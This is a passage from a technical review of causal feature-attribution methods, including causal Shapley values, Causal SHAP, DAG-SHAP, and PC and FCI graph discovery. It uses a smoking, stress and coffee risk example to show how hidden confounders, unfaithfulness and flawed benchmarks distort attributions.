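The two methods give different results when features interact. In the XOR example with the useless arrow, asymmetric values gave the first feature no credit because it always had to come before the second. Sun and colleagues regard this as a failure of externality. The graph requires the first feature to precede the second, but it doesn't fix the order of their two arrows into the output. Ordering the arrows separately lets the first feature receive credit for the interaction.

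They reject ordinary causal Shapley values for a different reason. They think that setting an effect to its observed value without also setting its cause is not a coherent intervention. In the coffee data, this would mean making people drink 19 units although they smoke an average amount. Coffee's single causal point came from this intervention. The objection seems too strong, because a free coffee machine at work could make people drink more coffee without changing how much they smoke, and the do-operator exists to describe such cases. The objection is stronger if the aim is to explain how this person came to have these values.

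Sun and colleagues argue that their method is the only one with all four properties, and they report better attributions than existing methods on both synthetic and real data. That uniqueness matters only to readers who want all four. An auditor might well reject exogeneity, because it gives coffee zero for the example person even though changing the coffee entry would change the prediction. A doctor would object that all the scores still concern the model's output. For the second patient, coffee's 0.9 is as misleading here as it is under asymmetric values.

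Janzing and colleagues proposed *intrinsic causal contribution*, which divides the outcome's variance among the system's independent, exogenous noise sources. In the smoking data, the variance of risk is 30.76, of which the noise in smoking contributes 16, the noise in stress 5.76, the noise in risk itself 9 and the noise in coffee nothing. These figures describe the population, not one patient. Sun and colleagues also point out that a graph and observational data do not generally identify the noise without further assumptions.

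### When the graph is right and the split still looks wrong

Sometimes no choice of graph among the features produces the explanation people expect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks the credit score of male applicants and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. Gender seems to be the whole explanation, because the bank never looked at her credit. But either fact alone would have guaranteed a rejection, so if gender and credit are independent, marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all divide the blame equally between them. Asymmetric Shapley values would put all of it on whichever feature came first in the order.

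The framework includes a score outside the Shapley family, *probabilistic causal impact*. It measures whether changing a candidate cause would have changed the outcome with some other facts of the case held fixed, averaged over many choices of which facts to hold. For example, Alice never had a credit check, so one fact that can be held fixed is that she did not fail one. With that fact fixed, she would have got the loan if she had been a man, so gender scores higher than credit. The method requires a trained causal model that can simulate such alternatives for an individual, which is much more than a graph. The score can also depend on how the analyst weights the facts to hold fixed.

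### The methods side by side

The table gives the scores for smoking, stress and coffee, in that order. All rows use the correct graph. The methods that explain a prediction are applied to model B.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs to know | Example person | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | sets the known features by intervention | order of the features, and where hidden causes link them | 3, 0, 1 | 0.15, 0, 0.95 |
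| Causal SHAP | also multiplies by causal weights and rescales | graph with the outcome, and effect sizes | 4, 0, 0 | 1.1, 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | admits only orders with causes first | partial order of the features | 4, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0.9 |
| Shapley Flow, credit leaving the sources | credits arrows | graph of the features | 4, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0.9 (from coffee's own noise) |
| Shapley Flow, credit entering the model | credits arrows | graph of the features | 2, 0, 2 | 0.1, 0, 1 |
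| do-Shapley values | replaces the model's output with the outcome | graph with the outcome | 4, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| cc-Shapley | observes the feature and sets its context; uses the outcome | graph with the outcome | 4, 0, 1.95 | 0.2, 0, 1.26 |
| DAG-SHAP | intervenes on arrows and credits each feature's own part | graph of the features | 4, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0.9 |

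## Hidden variables and the other assumptions

All the scores in the last table depend on a correct graph, and PC can find the correct graph only if its assumptions hold. Causal sufficiency, the absence of hidden common causes, is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Causal SHAP inherits it from PC and IDA. In the irritable bowel data, for example, the assumption would fail if a recent course of antibiotics affected both a patient's gut bacteria and their symptoms, but nobody recorded it.

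### Deleting stress from the data

Suppose the hospital never asked its patients about stress, so the data contain only smoking, coffee and risk. Stress still raises both coffee consumption and risk, but we can't hold it fixed. Coffee and risk have a partial correlation of 0.56 given smoking. The other two pairs also stay dependent whatever we hold fixed, so with enough rows PC deletes no edges. It also finds no colliders, because it looks for them only between unconnected variables, so it returns a triangle of undirected edges.

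We can't tell from this triangle that a variable is missing. Earlier, we could detect a wrong graph by testing the independences it implied, but a graph that connects every pair of variables implies none.

If we tell PC only that risk comes last, two graphs remain, and IDA gives these effects per unit:

| Graph | Effect of smoking | Effect of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| smoking → coffee, both → risk | 2 | 0.96 |
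| coffee → smoking, both → risk | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| the truth | 2 | 0 |

The averages are 1.04 for smoking and 0.98 for coffee. Coffee therefore gets about 48 percent of the causal weight, compared with none when the data included stress.

Leaving out stress also changes the model. The best linear predictor of risk becomes 1.2 + 0.08·smoking + 0.96·coffee, which still predicts 20 for the example person. With the averaged weights, and unknown features filled in along the first graph, Causal SHAP gives smoking 2.14 and coffee 1.86. These scores are wrong for both the doctor, who needs 4 and 0, and the auditor, who needs 0.16 and 3.84 because this model relies almost entirely on coffee. Choosing one of the two graphs doesn't help, since the first gives coffee 1.23 points and the second gives it 3.99.

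Hidden causes are less of a problem when explaining a model's output than when explaining a patient's actual risk. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each model input as if it were a medical treatment and estimate its effect on the model's output. They assume that no unobserved variable affects both, and they say this assumption cannot be tested from observational data alone. It is nearly harmless here if the data include all of the model's inputs, because the model computes its output only from those inputs, so a hidden variable can affect the output only through them. A hidden variable can affect the patient's actual risk without changing any of the inputs.

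### How FCI differs from PC

The *FCI algorithm* (fast causal inference) does not assume causal sufficiency. Like the PC algorithm, it starts from a complete graph and deletes edges, but it puts a separate mark at each end of an edge. The mark can be an arrowhead, a tail or a circle, and a circle means that either of the other two is still possible. All marks start as circles.

1. FCI searches for separating sets among neighbours, as PC does, and gets a preliminary skeleton.
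2. It looks for colliders and draws arrowheads at them. An arrowhead means less than it does in PC. If the edge between A and B has an arrowhead at B, then B does not cause A. Whether A causes B depends on the mark at the other end.
3. It searches again. When some variables are hidden, two variables without a direct link may be separable only by a set that includes more distant variables. FCI uses the preliminary colliders to work out which ones could matter, tests sets of them and deletes further edges.
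4. It erases all the marks, finds the colliders again in the smaller skeleton and applies a longer list of orientation rules than Meek's. Jiji Zhang proved in 2008 that the full list is complete, so the final graph contains every mark that the independences determine.

The result is a *partial ancestral graph*, or PAG. An edge between coffee and risk can take these forms:

| Edge | Meaning | Coffee's credit |
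|---|---|---|
| coffee → risk | coffee causes risk, directly or through other variables | keep |
| coffee ↔ risk | neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause | remove |
| coffee o→ risk | risk does not cause coffee; coffee causes risk, or they share a hidden cause, or both | undecided |
| coffee o–o risk | nothing is settled | undecided |
| no edge | some set of measured variables separates them | remove, unless coffee may affect risk through another feature |

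Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use a simulation in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* to show how FCI can detect a hidden cause. They generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles, and gave each image a yes-or-no response. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the response, but they appeared more often alongside circles and horizontal bars. Images with a horizontal bar tended to lack a vertical one. They trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, then ran FCI on its predictions and a list of the shapes in each image, omitting circles from the list.

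The four remaining variables form a ring, in which vertical bars connect to horizontal bars, horizontal bars to rectangles, rectangles to the prediction, and the prediction back to vertical bars. Holding vertical bars fixed separates horizontal bars from the prediction. Rectangles lie between those two and are not in the separating set, so they are a collider. By the same reasoning, holding horizontal bars fixed separates vertical bars from rectangles, which makes the prediction a collider. The edge between rectangles and the prediction therefore has an arrowhead at each end, and FCI correctly concludes that a hidden variable, the circles, affects both. (Sani and his co-authors describe horizontal bars and the response as independent even with nothing held fixed. Their own equations give horizontal and vertical bars a correlation of −1/3, so this can't be right, but FCI needs only the independence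 given vertical bars.)

PC would find the same two colliders, but they require opposite directions for one edge, so it could not orient both. A hidden common cause can therefore produce this conflict even when every test is correct.

In the coffee triangle, every pair of variables is connected, so FCI finds no colliders and all six edge marks stay circles. We can add two facts from outside the data, that risk comes last and that drinking coffee does not make people smoke. The edges are then smoking o→ coffee, smoking o→ risk and coffee o→ risk. The graph no longer implies that coffee causes risk, but it does not restore coffee's attribution to zero. Smoking's effect on risk, which is real, is now as uncertain as coffee's.

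### What would settle coffee's edge

The simplest solution would be to measure stress, because PC could then separate coffee from risk. If that is impossible, a variable that affects coffee but has nothing to do with smoking or stress can help show that coffee does not cause risk. Suppose some patients have a free coffee machine at work. They drink more coffee, but their risk is the same as everyone else's, because coffee has no effect on it. The machine and risk are therefore independent, and both have an edge to coffee, so coffee is a collider between them. FCI draws an arrowhead at coffee on its edge to risk, which means that coffee does not cause risk. Risk comes last, so it cannot cause coffee either. The edge becomes coffee ↔ risk, and we can remove coffee's credit. If coffee did raise risk, people with a machine would have a higher risk, and FCI would find no collider.

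This argument works only if having a machine raises coffee drinking enough for us to detect coffee's effect. If half of the patients have a machine and drink 4 more units because of it, 800 rows would let us detect an effect in four samples out of five only if it were about 0.3 points per unit or larger. The machine must also be unrelated to stress, which would be false if employers installed machines mainly in stressful workplaces. Assigning machines at random would rule that out.

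Sani and colleagues point out that an analysis allowing for hidden causes everywhere may produce only weak results, and that background knowledge determines how much it can conclude. But background knowledge can also do harm if it is wrong. For example, telling FCI that coffee and risk have no hidden common cause would also determine the edge, but incorrectly.

### Explanations built on FCI

After the shapes, Sani and colleagues explained two neural networks trained on real images. One sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups with 87 percent accuracy. The other checked 239 chest X-rays for pneumonia, with about 75 percent accuracy on 50 test images. For each network, they gave FCI its predictions along with features that people had recorded, such as wing shape or fluid around the lungs. The network's inputs are pixels, not these features, so hidden common causes are possible even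 though the target is a model's output.

The researchers ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data, and counted how often each feature had an edge → or o→ to the prediction. The most consistent features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape for the birds, and collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), infiltration and fluid for the X-rays. These are plausible answers, but the count includes o→ edges, which can occur when a hidden variable causes both the feature and the prediction and the feature itself has no effect. A feature can therefore be a "possible cause" in every run without being a cause. Nobody knows the true causes, and the researchers suggest testing the features by altering one at a time in an image and checking whether the prediction changes.

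SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, highlighted regions of the same images. An auditor can't tell from a highlighted wing whether the network responded to its shape or its pattern. FCI can distinguish the two, and it needs only the predictions, so an auditor can use it even when the owner keeps the model secret.

Salgado and colleagues chose FCI because hidden confounders were likely in both of their data sets. They mention social and economic factors that influence both ticket class and survival for 891 *Titanic* passengers, and diet and exercise for 768 women tested for diabetes. Their method turns the learned graph into a set of arguments for and against each outcome, where an arrow counts as support if the two features correlate positively and as an attack if negatively. But their rule for merging graphs keeps only arrows, so the explanation leaves out the marks that would indicate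 a possible hidden cause.

The resulting explanations are easy to read. Death is associated with being male, in third class and on a cheap ticket, and survival with being female, in first class and on a more expensive ticket. Both explanations also include being under six and a half and boarding at Cherbourg, so those features cannot explain the difference in outcome. Salgado and colleagues report that the important features agree with those of SHAP and a decision tree. This agreement is weak support for a causal method, because SHAP would also rank a merely correlated feature highly. Salgado and colleagues present the explanations as plausible hypotheses.

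In *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026) keep the uncertainty for longer. To find which component of a system failed first, they pool data from normal and faulty operation, add a variable $F$ that is 0 for normal rows and 1 for faulty ones, and run FCI. They then estimate how much setting $F$ to 1 would change each component's behaviour, given its possible causes. Sometimes the PAG determines the answer. Otherwise they calculate lower and upper bounds for the probability, $[L_0,U_0]$ when $F$ is 0 and $[L_1,U_1]$ when $F$ is 1. They score the component by the larger of $|L_0-L_1|$ and $|U_0-U_1|$, averaged over the values of its possible causes.

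On simulated blackouts in a power grid with 41 lines, their method named the line that failed first in 43 percent of cases, against 21 percent for the best competitor. Results for memory leaks in an online shop varied between services. It always found the culprit in the shopping-cart service. In the payment service, the culprit was among the top three candidates in only 20 percent of cases, against 80 percent for each of the three competitors. (In the text, Caetano and his co-authors claim that it was within the top three for this service too, which contradicts their table.)

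If the bounds on a probability are 0.2 and 0.8 in both states, the score is zero, even though the probability may have risen from 0.2 to 0.8. Reporting the bounds themselves would be safer for attribution.

### Effects that no amount of data can determine

An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the measured variables determine it. Witter and colleagues give an example of an effect that is not identifiable. A hidden variable $u$ and a noise term $e$ are independent and both standard normal, and $x=u$. In one world, $y=x-u+e$, and in another, $y=e$. Both worlds produce the same data, in which $x$ and $y$ are independent. But setting $x$ to 1 raises the expected value of $y$ by 1 in the first world and doesn't change it in the second.

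Daniel Malinsky and Peter Spirtes extended IDA to such situations in *Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (2016). Their method, LV-IDA (for "latent variable"), goes through the graphs that a PAG allows and runs the appropriate regression for each. It returns no number for a graph in which hidden confounding makes every regression unreliable. For the coffee triangle with our two added facts, it would give an effect of 0 for the graphs with coffee ↔ risk and no number for the rest. This result is less convenient than 0.96 or 0.99, but it includes the true effect, which is 0.

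Do-Shapley values require the effect of setting every coalition of features to be identifiable. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any group of them, and therefore every do-Shapley value. If any single-feature effect is not identifiable, the attribution fails. With 31 features, an analyst therefore needs 31 checks instead of up to two billion, and can do them all before training a model.

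If an expert draws the correct graph for the deleted-stress data, it has smoking → coffee, smoking → risk and coffee ↔ risk. The effect of smoking is identifiable, and coffee has no directed path to risk, so the example person's do-Shapley values are 4 for smoking and 0 for coffee, even though nobody measured stress. If the expert also thinks that coffee may affect risk, the graph has both coffee → risk and coffee ↔ risk. The effect of setting coffee is then not identifiable, so neither score can be identified, because smoking's score also depends on how much coffee contributes when coffee is added first.

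The theorem applies to a single finished graph that includes the hidden common causes. A CPDAG or PAG does not meet these requirements, so an analyst who starts from data has to choose a graph that does. Witter and his co-authors used learned graphs without hidden causes in their experiments.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness is the assumption that rules out the first of the two worlds above, where the effect of $x$ and the influence of the hidden variable cancel exactly. Cancellation can also happen with every variable in the data. Suppose a drug lowers risk directly by 0.3 per dose but raises body weight by 0.5, and each unit of weight raises risk by 0.6. The indirect effect is +0.3, so the drug and risk are uncorrelated. PC deletes their edge with an empty separating set and takes weight for a collider:

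$$\text{drug}\rightarrow\text{weight}\leftarrow\text{risk}$$

Weight causes risk, but the graph now shows it as an effect of risk, so it would lose all its credit. No statistical test can expose the error, because the wrong graph could produce exactly these data. One sign of the error is an arrow that contradicts common sense or the order of events, such as one from a later outcome to an earlier measurement.

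Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, study how often such cancellations nearly occur. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are drawn from a continuous distribution. That defence does not cover finite samples, so the researchers use a stricter condition called *λ-strong-faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation between variables that the graph does not separate to be larger than λ in absolute value.

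Uhler and colleagues describe the unfaithful cases as surfaces in the space of possible arrow strengths. With three connected variables there are six surfaces, three flat ones that correspond to a missing arrow and three curved ones that correspond to a cancellation. The surfaces have no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes a layer around each one. With more variables and arrows, there are more surfaces, they curve more strongly, and the layers fill up the space. They find that the layers can take up a surprisingly large part of it even with ten variables, two neighbours each on average and a λ of only 0.01. *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) refines these results and examines singularities, such as points where a surface crosses itself, which affect the volume of the surrounding layer.

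The three-variable case shows roughly how often this problem occurs. If the noise terms have variance 1 and each arrow's strength is drawn at random between −1 and 1, then in roughly 40 percent of cases at least one correlation or partial correlation that should differ from zero is below 0.07 in absolute value, the threshold for 800 rows. About half of these cases are due to a weak arrow, and the rest to stronger effects that nearly cancel.

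The smallest λ that works for PC depends on the sample size and the number of variables. If the number of variables is fixed, it is of the order of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.035 for 800 rows. Smoking's partial correlation of 0.024 with risk given coffee is below that. With many variables, it is of the order of $\sqrt{q\log p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of variables and $q$ the largest number of neighbours. The irritable bowel data has 32 variables and 294 patients, which gives 0.19 if we assume three neighbours. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors, but most medical data sets probably have some nonzero true partial correlations below 0.19.

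FCI also needs faithfulness, and a near-cancellation can cause serious errors. If we delete stress again, but with only 800 rows, FCI will usually remove the edge between smoking and risk, as PC does on the full data, and record coffee as their separating set. FCI therefore treats coffee as a non-collider. If we have also specified that coffee does not cause smoking, the edge between them has an arrowhead at coffee, so the edge between coffee and risk must have a tail at coffee. FCI returns coffee → risk with no circles, which marks coffee as a definite cause of risk.

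Knowing the order of the variables is the best protection. Uhler and colleagues note that the problem then disappears, because we can regress each variable on the earlier ones and test every coefficient. In the drug example, regressing risk on the drug and weight gives coefficients of −0.3 and 0.6. In the full smoking data, regressing risk on the other three variables gives smoking a partial correlation of 0.31, which 800 rows are more than enough to detect. Knowing the order does not protect against hidden causes, however. With stress deleted, the same regression gives coffee 0.96.

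### Curves, feedback, selection and measurement error

**Linear and normal relations.** If the relations are curved, adjusting for a confounder by linear regression removes only part of its influence. Suppose very light and very heavy smokers both drink extra coffee and have extra risk, so that $0.25\,(\text{smoking}-5)^2$ is added to the equations for both. After linear adjustment for smoking and stress, coffee and risk keep a partial correlation of 0.35, and IDA gives coffee an effect of 0.67 instead of 0. A plot of the regression residuals against smoking would show a clear U shape, and adding the square of smoking to the regression would bring coffee's effect back to zero. Non-normal noise does less damage as long as the relations are linear, although extreme values can make the tests less accurate.

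The PC algorithm assumes **no cycles**, but stress can cause poor sleep, and poor sleep can cause stress. If each raises the other by 0.5 per unit, with equal noise, a regression of sleep problems on stress gives a slope of 0.8, because it includes the influence of sleep on stress. Raising stress by one unit and holding it there would raise sleep problems by only 0.5. An edge whose direction changes from one resample to the next may indicate feedback, although often there is just too little data. Repeated measurements are a better check. Stress on Monday can affect sleep on Monday night, which can affect stress on Tuesday, and a graph with a separate node for each day has no cycle.

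**Selection of the sample.** If a clinic admits only people whose risk is above average, it in effect holds a collider fixed. Smoking and stress are independent in the general population but have a correlation of −0.26 among the clinic's patients. PC connects them and no longer finds either collider, so all five edges in its graph stay undirected. The possible effects of coffee now include nonzero values, although every variable is in the data and every test is correct. An unexplained edge between two features is a typical symptom of selection. Comparing the patients with a survey of the general population can confirm it. FCI can also allow for selection, but its graphs then have additional edge types and more open marks.

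**Measurement error.** Patients often misreport how much they smoke. Suppose the recorded value differs from the true one by an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, half the standard deviation of smoking. True smoking then still varies among patients with the same recorded value, and coffee helps predict that variation. With stress in the data and everything else as before, coffee's estimated effect after adjustment is now 0.76 per unit, while smoking's falls from 2 to 1.6. In effect, true smoking has become a hidden common cause. This error shifts attribution from causes that are hard to measure to features that are easy to measure. The hospital could measure some patients' smoking a second time, for example with a blood test for nicotine products, to estimate the size of the error and correct the regression for it.

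### Reporting a range instead of a single score

When several graphs fit the data, we can compute and report the attributions for each one. For the deleted-stress triangle with risk last, the example person's do-Shapley values for smoking and coffee are 2.08 and 1.92 in the first graph, and 0.10 and 3.90 in the second. The scores should be kept in pairs, because smoking's 2.08 and coffee's 3.90 come from different graphs. With more features, an analyst can sample a few hundred graphs from the CPDAG, or from CPDAGs learned on resampled data, and report each feature's lowest and highest scores alongside some full sets of scores, each from a single graph.

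Coffee's range here runs from 1.92 to 3.90 and excludes the true value of zero, because both graphs assume that there is no hidden cause. To include hidden causes, we have to make assumptions about their strength. Keep the graph with smoking → coffee and add a hidden variable that is independent of smoking. Let one standard deviation of it raise coffee by $p$ units and risk directly by $q$ points. Coffee's variance among people who smoke the same amount is 5, so the effect of coffee that fits the data is

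$$\beta=0.96-\frac{pq}{5}.$$

Coffee's do-Shapley value for the example person is $2\beta$, and smoking's is $4-2\beta$. For $p=2$, the result depends on $q$ as follows:

| Effect of the hidden variable on risk, $q$ | Effect of coffee, $\beta$ | Smoking's score | Coffee's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 3.04 | 0.96 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3.6 | −0.48 | 4.96 | −0.96 |

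The third row is correct, since one standard deviation of stress raises coffee by 2 units and risk by 2.4 points. But the data fit all four rows equally well, so someone has to judge how strong a hidden cause could be, and comparing it with a measured cause can help. One standard deviation of smoking raises both coffee and risk by 4, so its $pq$ is 16. A hidden variable with a $pq$ of 4.8, less than a third of that, is enough to remove coffee's effect entirely. A doctor who considers such a variable plausible should not tell the patient that coffee matters. If removing the effect took a $pq$ of 50, the finding would be much harder to dismiss.

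This calculation assumes that nothing hidden affects both smoking and risk. Without that assumption, it would need a second pair of strengths, and smoking's total effect would have its own range.

Causal SHAP reports one number per feature because Ng and colleagues average the possible effects before they calculate the weights. Running the calculation once for each possible graph would give a range instead, and would take little computation for a small number of features, but the final rescaling might make that range very wide. Do-Shapley values don't have this problem, but Witter and colleagues leave their sensitivity to a wrong graph for future work. Caetano and colleagues calculate bounds that allow for hidden causes, but only for the effect of a failure on each component separately. A Shapley version would have to carry such bounds through every coalition. Taking the worst case for each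 coalition separately would make the ranges too wide, because the coalitions share the same unknowns. In the table, for example, one unknown $\beta$ moves the two scores in opposite directions, and their sum is always 4.

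## Testing whether the attributions have improved

The steps so far do not show whether the new scores are better than ordinary SHAP values. Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on four data sets. Two are simulated: the lung-cancer data from the running example and the cardiovascular data. Each has 800 rows for training and 200 for testing. The other two are medical data sets, one on irritable bowel syndrome with 368 people and 31 features, and one on colorectal cancer with 22,901 rows and 21 features.

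Ng and colleagues compared Causal SHAP with five other methods. Independent SHAP and Kernel SHAP use the marginal rule, and On-Manifold SHAP uses the conditional rule. Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values use a causal graph, which the researchers obtained using PC and IDA.

### A reference without coffee

Measuring errors requires correct scores to compare with. Ng and colleagues get their reference scores by applying SHAP only to features that have a causal path to the outcome and are not affected by other features. For lung-cancer risk, these are smoking and stress. This reference suits the doctor's question, because coffee can't receive any credit when it is left out of the model. An auditor would need a different reference, because model B's marginal scores of 2, 0 and 2 would count as errors when compared with 4 and 0.

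| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee | Published "RMSE" | Sum of squares, smoking and stress | Actual RMSE, counting coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.2171 | 0.2507 | absent | | | |
| Causal SHAP | 5.3462 | 0.2600 | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0168 | 0.07 |
| Independent SHAP | 3.9467 | 0.1031 | 1.8163 | 1.6357 | 1.6357 | 1.28 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 5.9366 | 1.9125 | −0.0805 | 3.2792 | 3.2793 | 1.05 |
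| Kernel SHAP | 3.2405 | 0.3620 | 1.9514 | 3.9193 | 3.9193 | 1.60 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.1600 | 0.2600 | 0 | 8.8037 | 9.3459 | 1.77 |
| On-Manifold SHAP | 2.0104 | 1.8759 | 1.9798 | 12.9241 | 12.9242 | 2.37 |

The paper calls its error measure RMSE, the root mean squared error, but most of the printed figures are, apart from rounding, the sum of the squared errors for smoking and stress. For Independent SHAP, that sum is (5.2171 − 3.9467)² + (0.2507 − 0.1031)² = 1.6357. The figure for Shapley Flow matches neither the RMSE nor this sum, although it would match the sum if smoking's score were 2.25 instead of 2.16. The last column gives the actual RMSE over all three features, with 0 as the correct score for coffee.

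Causal SHAP ranks first on every measure. However, the published figures leave out coffee, the feature whose attribution the method is meant to correct. Independent SHAP ranks second in those figures even though it gives coffee 1.8 points. When coffee is included, asymmetric Shapley values move up to second.

The table appears to describe a single person, because the scores of Independent SHAP and On-Manifold SHAP both add up to 5.8661. Asymmetric Shapley values should add up to about the same amount, but they add up to 7.77. Independent SHAP and Kernel SHAP should agree closely, since both use the marginal rule, but they differ by 0.7 for smoking. These differences could come from sampling or different reference data, and they are much larger than Causal SHAP's error of 0.13.

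### What a single case can hide

This person's stress level is almost average, which hides the distortion that the causal weights produce. With model A and the correct graph, we can calculate that distortion exactly. If smoking truly contributes $u$ points and stress $w$ points, Causal SHAP's score for smoking is off by

$$\frac{uw}{2.5u+1.5w},$$

and its score for stress is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. For contributions like those in the reference, the error is only 0.1. For a person with smoking and stress both at 7, it is 0.7. For the earlier light smoker with a stress level of 7.7, it is 46.

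The error exceeds about 0.5 points in half of the population. The denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, so the mean squared error over the whole population is infinite. An average over the 200 test cases would depend mostly on the few worst ones, so the median error and the share of scores with the wrong sign would be more informative. Ordinary marginal SHAP has no error on model A, so a fair test has to include both models that use coffee and models that don't.

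The cardiovascular results are also less clear than the ranking suggests. The reference values are 0.55 for diet and 3.64 for sleep, while Causal SHAP gives 0.24 and 2.24. Its RMSE for these two features is 1.01, compared with 1.32 for Shapley Flow and 1.81 to 2.61 for the other methods. Ng and colleagues leave body-mass index out of the comparison, although it is the only direct cause of risk among the features. The reference values include the whole effect of diet and sleep, whereas Causal SHAP assigns part of that effect to body-mass index, so its values would be below the reference even if it made no errors.

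Asymmetric Shapley values, by contrast, should match this reference almost perfectly, because they also give diet and sleep their whole effect, but the published scores are close to zero (0.03 and 0.04). In the lung-cancer data, stress should get about 0.25 by the same reasoning, but it gets 1.91. An implementation error seems a more likely explanation than a weakness of the method. The synthetic experiments therefore don't establish that Causal SHAP is better than correctly computed asymmetric values.

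Both simulations also satisfy PC's assumptions unusually well. The relations are linear, there are no hidden causes, and colliders determine the direction of every arrow. But PC can still miss the edge between smoking and risk with 800 rows, and Ng and colleagues report only one successful graph for each data set. Generating each data set 100 times and rerunning the whole procedure would show how often it succeeds. A run should count as a success only if it removes the credit given to coffee and preserves the credit given to smoking.

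### Why the insertion test cannot detect spurious credit

Nobody knows the correct attributions for the two medical data sets, so Ng and colleagues use the insertion test, which researchers developed for images. They rank the features by attribution score, give them to the model one at a time, starting with the highest, and measure how well the model predicts after each addition. If the ranking is good, the model should predict well with only a few features.

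The table gives three measures of a random forest's predictions, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for AUROC. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier heart-disease study, and higher values are better. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong predictions, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For both of these, lower values are better.

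| Method | Bowel data: AUROC | Cross-entropy / Brier | Colorectal data: AUROC | Cross-entropy / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.4645 / 0.1464 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 | 0.6735 / 0.2397 |
| On-Manifold SHAP | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.4644 / 0.1461 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 | 0.6781 / 0.2416 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.4674 / 0.1474 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 | 0.6766 / 0.2410 |
| Independent SHAP | 0.8527 ± 0.0326 | 0.4779 / 0.1517 | 0.5886 ± 0.0337 | 0.6893 / 0.2475 |
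| Shapley Flow | 0.8274 ± 0.0359 | 0.5233 / 0.1706 | 0.5868 ± 0.0262 | 0.6864 / 0.2463 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8225 ± 0.0356 | 0.5327 / 0.1756 | 0.6177 ± 0.0170 | 0.6750 / 0.2406 |

Causal SHAP has the highest AUROC on both data sets, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.0005 on the bowel data and 0.0008 on the colorectal data. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each difference is more than ten times as large. The colorectal results are also too close to chance for the methods to differ much. Always predicting a probability of 50 percent would give a cross-entropy of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, hardly worse than the best colorectal results in the table.

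Causal SHAP's lead over Shapley Flow and asymmetric values on the bowel data is larger, 0.03 to 0.04. Ng and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses causal relationships more effectively. But On-Manifold SHAP, which uses no causal graph, does just as well on these data. (Elsewhere in the paper, in a test of how many random samples the method needs, Causal SHAP's AUROC on the bowel data is only 0.568. The paper does not explain the difference.)

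The larger problem is that the test measures how useful the features are for prediction, and a merely correlated feature can be very useful. The next table shows this for the smoking data, giving the percentage of the variance in risk that the predictions explain after each insertion. In the first version of the test, we make the best possible prediction from the features inserted so far. In the second, we use model B and set the remaining features to their averages.

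| Order of insertion | Best possible prediction | Mean | Model B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, stress, coffee | 52.0, 70.7, 70.7 | 64.5 | 39.0, 54.5, 69.9 | 54.5 |
| coffee, smoking, stress | 67.0, 67.0, 70.7 | 68.2 | 50.6, 63.6, 69.9 | 61.4 |

Ranking coffee first gives the best insertion score in both versions, so a method that correctly moved coffee to the bottom of the list would score worse than one that left it at the top. The insertion test is useful for choosing a short list of inputs for a prediction model, but its score cannot show whether spurious credit has fallen.

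### Simulations with a known effect

In simulations, the effects of interventions can serve as a causal standard for attribution scores. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Causal Integrated Gradients* for systems with 100 to 1,000 features. Their method, CIG, extends integrated gradients, which moves every input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. CIG also follows changes that pass from one feature to another along a known causal graph.

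For each feature, they calculated how much the model's expected output changes when an intervention moves that feature from the baseline to its actual value, while the other features without causes stay as they are. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the features in the same order. For features without causes, CIG's ranking was almost perfect, and causal Shapley values came close. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. CIG and causal Shapley values both received the true equations of the system, so this experiment tests the attribution formulas but not the learning of the graph.

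This standard still concerns the model's output. With averages as the baseline, it would give the example person effects of 4 for smoking, 0 for stress and 2 for coffee under model B. Causal SHAP gives 4, 0 and 0, so it would rank coffee too low.

Sun and colleagues built another set of reference scores to evaluate DAG-SHAP. They split each feature into several copies, one for each arrow that leaves it, and calculated asymmetric causal values on the enlarged graph. They chose this construction because it meets their four requirements for an attribution. On their synthetic data with a neural network, DAG-SHAP had a mean absolute error of 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal SHAP, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric values. Causal Shapley values were nearly perfect in one benchmark but far behind marginal SHAP in this one, so a ranking of methods can only be interpreted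 together with the definition of a correct score it uses.

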